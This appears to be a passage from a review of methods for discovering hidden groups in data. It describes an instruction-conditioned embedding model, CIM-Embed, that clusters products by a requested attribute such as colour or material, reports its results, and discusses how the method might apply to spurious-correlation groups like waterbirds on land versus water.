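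Someone who already suspects an attribute could instead ask for clusters based on it. *CIM-Embed* (Xu, Xie et al., 2026) trains an embedding model that takes an image, a text and an instruction, such as to group by colour or by material. In training, the same two products can count as similar under one instruction and different under another, so a red and a blue wooden cup would belong together by material and apart by colour. The method then embeds every product with the instruction and clusters the vectors with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that doesn't need the number of clusters.

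The tests use products from an online shop and don't involve spurious correlations. They cover 449 grouping tasks on 5,373 products from categories absent from training. The average V-measure was 95.0 out of 100, compared with 53.1 for the best general-purpose embedding. Xu and colleagues chose HDBSCAN's settings using the evaluation labels, but the score was practically the same, 95.2, when they chose them on other product categories.

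The result is still relevant to hidden groups because it shows that an instruction can change how the same objects are embedded, so that a standard clustering algorithm finds the requested split. If asking about the background could change the embeddings of bird photographs in this way, other variation would interfere much less. It is an open question whether this works for a group of 56 images among thousands. The shop tasks average about 33 products each, and the model also reads each product's title and description, which may state the colour or material.

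Xu and colleagues also ran the trained model on playing cards, synthetic scenes and natural photographs without further training. It improved the clusters there too, but they caution that better clusters don't necessarily mean that the model switches reliably from one instruction to another. Finding groups defined by a spurious attribute depends on that switch, because a model that sorts waterbirds into gulls and ducks whatever the instruction would not separate the waterbirds on land from those on water.
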